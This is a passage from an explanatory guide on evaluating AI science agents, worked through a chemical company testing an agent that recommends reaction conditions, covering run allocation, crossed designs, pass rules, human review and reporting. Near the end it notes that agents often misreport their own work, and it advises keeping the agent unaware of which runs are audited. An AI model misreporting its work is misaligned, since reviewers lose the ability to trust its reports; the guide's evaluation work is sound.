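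Too much consistency can also prevent discoveries. On the power-grid benchmark, Claude Opus found the important improvement in two of four runs. If the true chance is 50% per run, four independent runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. If the team instead fixes the approach after the first run, the chance stays at 50%, however many times the agent repeats that approach.

The scientist with the patient records could use several runs to try different analyses of the first hospital's data, then choose one and keep its code unchanged when applying it to the second hospital's data. Mechanist adds variety at the checking stage too. A verification agent tests whether a supported conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. This takes more computing time than repeating the original analysis, but it can expose an error that every repeat would share.

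## Planning a full test and deciding whether the agent passes

Suppose a chemical company has an agent that recommends reaction conditions. When a chemist names a product, the agent searches published papers, analyses the laboratory's earlier results, and recommends a temperature, reaction time and amount of catalyst. The company wants to know whether its laboratories should follow these recommendations instead of their standard recipes.

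### Stating the claim

The company claims that, for one family of reactions, the agent's conditions give a higher yield than the standard recipe. The claim should hold in any of the company's laboratories, with either of two reactors, and whether the chemist's instructions are detailed or terse. Without these details, "the agent improves yields" would be too vague to test.

In each run, the agent recommends one set of reaction conditions. The laboratory carries out one reaction under those conditions and another with its standard recipe. The agent then receives both yields and writes a report. The result of the run is the gain, the agent's yield minus the standard one. Xu and colleagues advise fixing this unit of success before collecting any data. Otherwise, if the yields are disappointing, a tester could switch to counting how often the agent produced a usable recommendation and report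 a success rate of 100%.

The tester should vary the conditions that will differ in real use and might change the result. A reaction whose standard recipe is already close to the best possible is also worth including, because agents don't always recognise when to leave something unchanged. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had access to specialised scientific models. On a set of astronomy questions, the agents' base model could score 97% by itself, while the specialised model scored 67%. The agents used the specialised model in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%.

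### Dividing 24 runs among laboratories

The company can afford 24 runs. Earlier trials suggest that the laboratories' true average gains have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 6. If m laboratories share N runs equally, the standard error of the average gain is

√( 4²/m + 6²/N )

| Laboratories | Runs in each | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% margin (points) |
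|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4.2 | Impossible to calculate |
| 2 | 12 | 3.1 | ±39 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.0 | ±5.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.9 | ±4.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.5 | ±3.0 |

The tester calculates the margin from the differences between the laboratories' averages. The margin is very large with only two laboratories because two averages give very little information about how much laboratories vary.

As with the reaction yields earlier, the tester can't measure this variation from runs in one laboratory. If the agent's gain there is 4 points above the company-wide average, all 24 results are about 4 points too high but no more spread out, so the tester would calculate a standard error of only 1.2 points (6/√24).

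Random variation between runs can also make laboratories look more different than they are. With four runs in each laboratory, the measured averages would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, although the true averages have a standard deviation of 4. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark tasks, whose measured success rates differ partly because each task gets only a few attempts.

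*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for reworked versions of coding tasks. It concludes that a tester with a fixed number of runs should use each one on a new version. The equivalent here would be 24 laboratories with one run each. But an extra version of a coding task costs little, while an extra laboratory needs equipment, calibration and trained staff. Taking that cost into account, the best number of runs per laboratory is

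(6/4) × √(cost of adding a laboratory / cost of a run)

If adding a laboratory costs as much as four runs, the best number of runs per laboratory is three. The company instead chooses six laboratories with four runs each. This is almost as precise as eight laboratories with three runs each, and it lets every laboratory try each combination of reactor and instructions once.

### Crossing the conditions

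A test that covers every combination of conditions has a crossed design. A smaller test would start with the old reactor and detailed instructions, change the reactor, change it back, and then change the instructions. This would miss an agent that fails only when the new reactor is combined with terse instructions. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another.

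Wiedmann and colleagues found interactions in a much larger crossed test. They varied five factors, including the information the agent received, its time limit and the size of its base model, and ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four scientific tasks. With small and medium models, more time let more runs finish but lowered the average score of the finished runs. With the largest model, more time raised both the number of finished runs and their average score. A tester who tried only the largest model would have been wrong about how extra time affects the smaller models' scores.

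Repeating each combination was also important, because in 42% of cases the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between combinations explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same combination. Averaging five runs raises that share to about 81%, so Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for each combination. The company's design includes six runs for each combination, one per laboratory.

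Six runs for each combination of reactor and instructions are enough to detect only a large interaction. The average effect of changing the reactor is the difference between 12 runs and 12 others, and its standard error is 2.4 points. The interaction is the difference between the reactor's effect under detailed instructions and its effect under terse ones, which raises the standard error to 4.9 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many runs.

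Xu and colleagues propose a crossed design to test whether an improvement comes from choosing better experiments or from carrying them out better. Suppose the standard recipe yields 70% with an old robot. The agent's recipe raises this to 74%, a better robot raises it to 73%, and both together raise it to 82%. Of the 12-point improvement, 4 points come from the recipe, 3 from the robot, and 5 from combining the two.

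### When the full grid is too expensive

Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, and running each one six times would take 192 runs. A tester can save runs by testing a carefully chosen part of the grid. Suppose the company also wants to compare two batches of catalyst. The full grid now has eight combinations, but the tester can run just the four below, in which every pair of settings appears once. In this example, the gain is 10 points unless the new reactor is combined with terse instructions.

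| Reactor | Instructions | Catalyst | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Detailed | Old batch | 10 |
| New | Terse | Old batch | −10 |
| New | Detailed | New batch | 10 |
| Old | Terse | New batch | 10 |

These runs detect the failure but don't identify its cause. The average gain is 0 with the old catalyst batch and 10 with the new one, so the batch seems to matter even though it has no effect. To check, the tester can try the new reactor and terse instructions with the new batch. If the gain is still −10, the batch isn't responsible. Testing pairs of settings saves more runs when there are more conditions. Six well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings for five conditions, although they could miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once.

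Another option is to do more runs of the scenarios where a failure would do the most harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 824 recorded runs of 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Their method starts with each scenario's importance, updates its risk estimate after every run, and uses that estimate to choose the next scenario. It cut the share of the budget spent on scenarios that never failed from 34% to 2.8%. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the size of the collection.

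A tester who uses a method designed to find failures will see more of them than a typical user would, so the share of failed runs will overstate the agent's ordinary failure rate. The tester should therefore keep some runs for a random sample of real requests and calculate the failure rate from those alone.

### Fixing the rules before the first run

The company decides that the agent passes only if it meets four requirements:

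- The 95% confidence interval for the average gain lies entirely above zero.
- The average gain is above zero in each of the four combinations of reactor and instructions.
- No recommendation exceeds the reactor's safety limits.
- The numbers and explanations hold up in a random sample of the agent's reports.

A good agent could fail the second requirement through bad luck. If the true gain were 6 points in every combination, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one average would fall below zero. The company accepts this risk because it would rather repeat a test than miss a failure.

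The third requirement allows no exceptions, which follows Rabanser and colleagues in treating safety as a hard constraint. But 24 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 12%, so the reactor's own software should also block unsafe settings.

The rules also have to cover runs that go wrong. If the agent crashes, a chemist would use the standard recipe, so the run counts as a gain of zero. If the reactor breaks down, the laboratory repeats the reaction with the same recommendation and reports both attempts.

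Finally, the company needs a stopping rule. It could complete all 24 runs and then analyse them. If the tester also checked for a significant result halfway and stopped on finding one, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it would be about 14%. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted risk among the checks, for example by allowing 1% halfway and 4% at the end. If the agent recommended something dangerous, the tester would still stop immediately and fail it.

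### Passing on average and failing where it matters

Each laboratory does its four runs in random order, so that gradual changes in its equipment don't favour one combination. These are the average gains:

| Average gain (points) | Detailed instructions | Terse instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old reactor | 11 | 10 |
| New reactor | 12 | −9 |

The overall average is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11, so the agent meets the first requirement. It fails the second because its recommendations are worse than the standard recipe when the new reactor is combined with terse instructions (95% interval −17 to −1). Changing one condition at a time would have led us to expect a gain of 11 points for this combination, since the new reactor alone raises the gain by 1 point and terse instructions alone lower it by 1.

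Weighting the average by real use would hide the problem further. If only 5% of requests combined the new reactor with terse instructions, the average gain would be 10 points. That average may be acceptable when a bad recommendation wastes only a cheap reaction, but not when it ruins a scarce ingredient.

The tester then draws six of the 24 runs at random for closer checking. If six runs contained a fault that the check could detect, the sample would have an 86% chance of including at least one of them. If only two did, the chance would be 45%. The agent shouldn't know which runs the tester will check. If the tester finds a serious fault, they need to check all 24.

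In this sample, every reported yield traces to the right instrument file. But two of the runs come from the failed combination, and in both the agent blamed a weak batch of catalyst. The tester tries fresh catalyst, which should restore the yield if the agent was right, but the yield stays low.

The temperature log shows the real cause. The agent had set the reactor to 80 °C, but the mixture reached only 68 °C. The old reactor's setting controls the temperature of the mixture, while the new one's controls the temperature of the heating jacket around it. Only the detailed instructions, not the terse ones, mentioned this difference.

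The company could restrict the agent to the three combinations that worked, where the average gain was 11 points. That figure is probably too high because the company would be choosing those combinations for their good results, and Xu and colleagues would require fresh runs to confirm it. The company could instead fix the fault and retest all four combinations, since a change that helps one could harm another.

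Telling the agent to be more careful probably wouldn't fix it. When Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents more and more firmly to check their answers, the share of runs in which they checked against a reference rose only from 19% to 22%. Giving the agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled that share. The tool had access to the correct answers, which a real laboratory wouldn't have, but the company could instead connect the agent to a thermometer in the mixture.

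### How much review the results will get

The evidence needed to pass an agent depends on who will check its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised and fails unpredictably.

Suppose the company will accept that 2% of all recommendations are bad and reach the reactor, and that a reviewing chemist catches 80% of the bad ones.

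| Review | Bad recommendations that reach the reactor, if 10% are bad | Highest acceptable failure rate for the agent | Runs without a failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist reviews every recommendation | 2% | 10% | 29 |
| A chemist reviews a random fifth | 8.4% | 2.4% | About 125 |
| Nobody reviews them | 10% | 2% | 149 |

Reviewing a sample stops few bad recommendations, because the chemist never sees most of them. It is more useful for noticing that the agent has become worse. If a chemist reviews 20 recommendations a week and the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the weekly chance of catching at least one bad recommendation rises from 28% to 81%. Because the chemist will sometimes catch one even when the failure rate hasn't changed, a single bad recommendation is a reason to check more of them but doesn't prove that the agent has become worse.

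The company should also measure the 80%, for example by mixing some known bad recommendations with the real ones. Chemists who have seen the agent do well for months may check less carefully.

Even 24 perfect runs would have been five short of the 29 needed for use with full review. Once a corrected agent has 29 perfect runs, the company can collect the other 120 during normal work, while chemists still review every recommendation. It must count a bad recommendation as a failure even if the chemists reject it, and start again if it changes the agent.

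The community roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026) recommends a similar progression. It advises matching an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and increasing that autonomy only as evidence of reliability accumulates. For actions with serious consequences, it also recommends a check against measurements that the agent doesn't control. A separate temperature probe could provide such measurements.

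### What to report

The company's report should let another laboratory repeat the test and see what it left out.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Claim | The reactions, laboratories, reactors and instructions it covers, and the rules for passing |
| Versions | The base model, scaffold, tools and reactor software, with calibration dates |
| Prompts | The exact instructions for the agent and for any AI judge |
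| Runs | Every run started, including crashes and repeats, with its trace |
| Results | The average and each combination separately, with intervals |
| Human work | Who reviewed, corrected or repaired what |
| Cost | Computing, materials, instrument time and staff time |
| Limits | The conditions that nobody tested |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes the judge's prompt and model in its minimum set of records, because changing either could change the scores. The agent's exact prompt can also affect the scores. Ding and colleagues cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt's formatting moved scores by up to 76 points. Yet only 71% of the systems they examined had released their prompts.

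*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a benchmark that records every attempt, including failed ones, because losing difficult runs to crashes would make the results look better than they are.

In November, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026) published a checklist in *ACORN* for research that uses AI agents. Its 17 core and five optional items include which agent the researchers used, what instructions they gave it, who made each decision and how people verified the output. The agent drafts the answers from its conversation history, and the researchers correct and approve them. This saves time, but agents often misreport their own work, so someone should compare the draft with the logs. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek leave final responsibility with the human authors.

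For automated laboratories, *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* proposes measuring the cost of reaching a target, the best result within a fixed budget, and how often the agent breaks a constraint. It also suggests adding controlled drift to the simulated experiments and measuring how much worse the agent does. Xu and colleagues add the share of started experiments that produce a valid measurement, and the share of claims presented as confirmed that independent tests haven't confirmed. If an agent presents ten findings as confirmed and independent tests have confirmed seven, that last share is 30%.

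None of these proposals is an established standard. ACORN is at version 0.1.0, and Xu and colleagues describe their measures as their own. In their roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues set first-year targets that include checking results throughout an experiment and developing a shared benchmark of reproducibility and efficiency. They want each run to have an auditable record of the plan, tool calls, data and model versions, human approvals and evaluation results. Their benchmark would also report measures such as the energy used per validated experiment and the extra work of verification.

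The company's list of untested conditions would include other reaction families, laboratories outside the company and any later base model. A new model could change which conditions matter. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main tests, the information given to the agent had the largest effect on its score, but when they switched to Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more.
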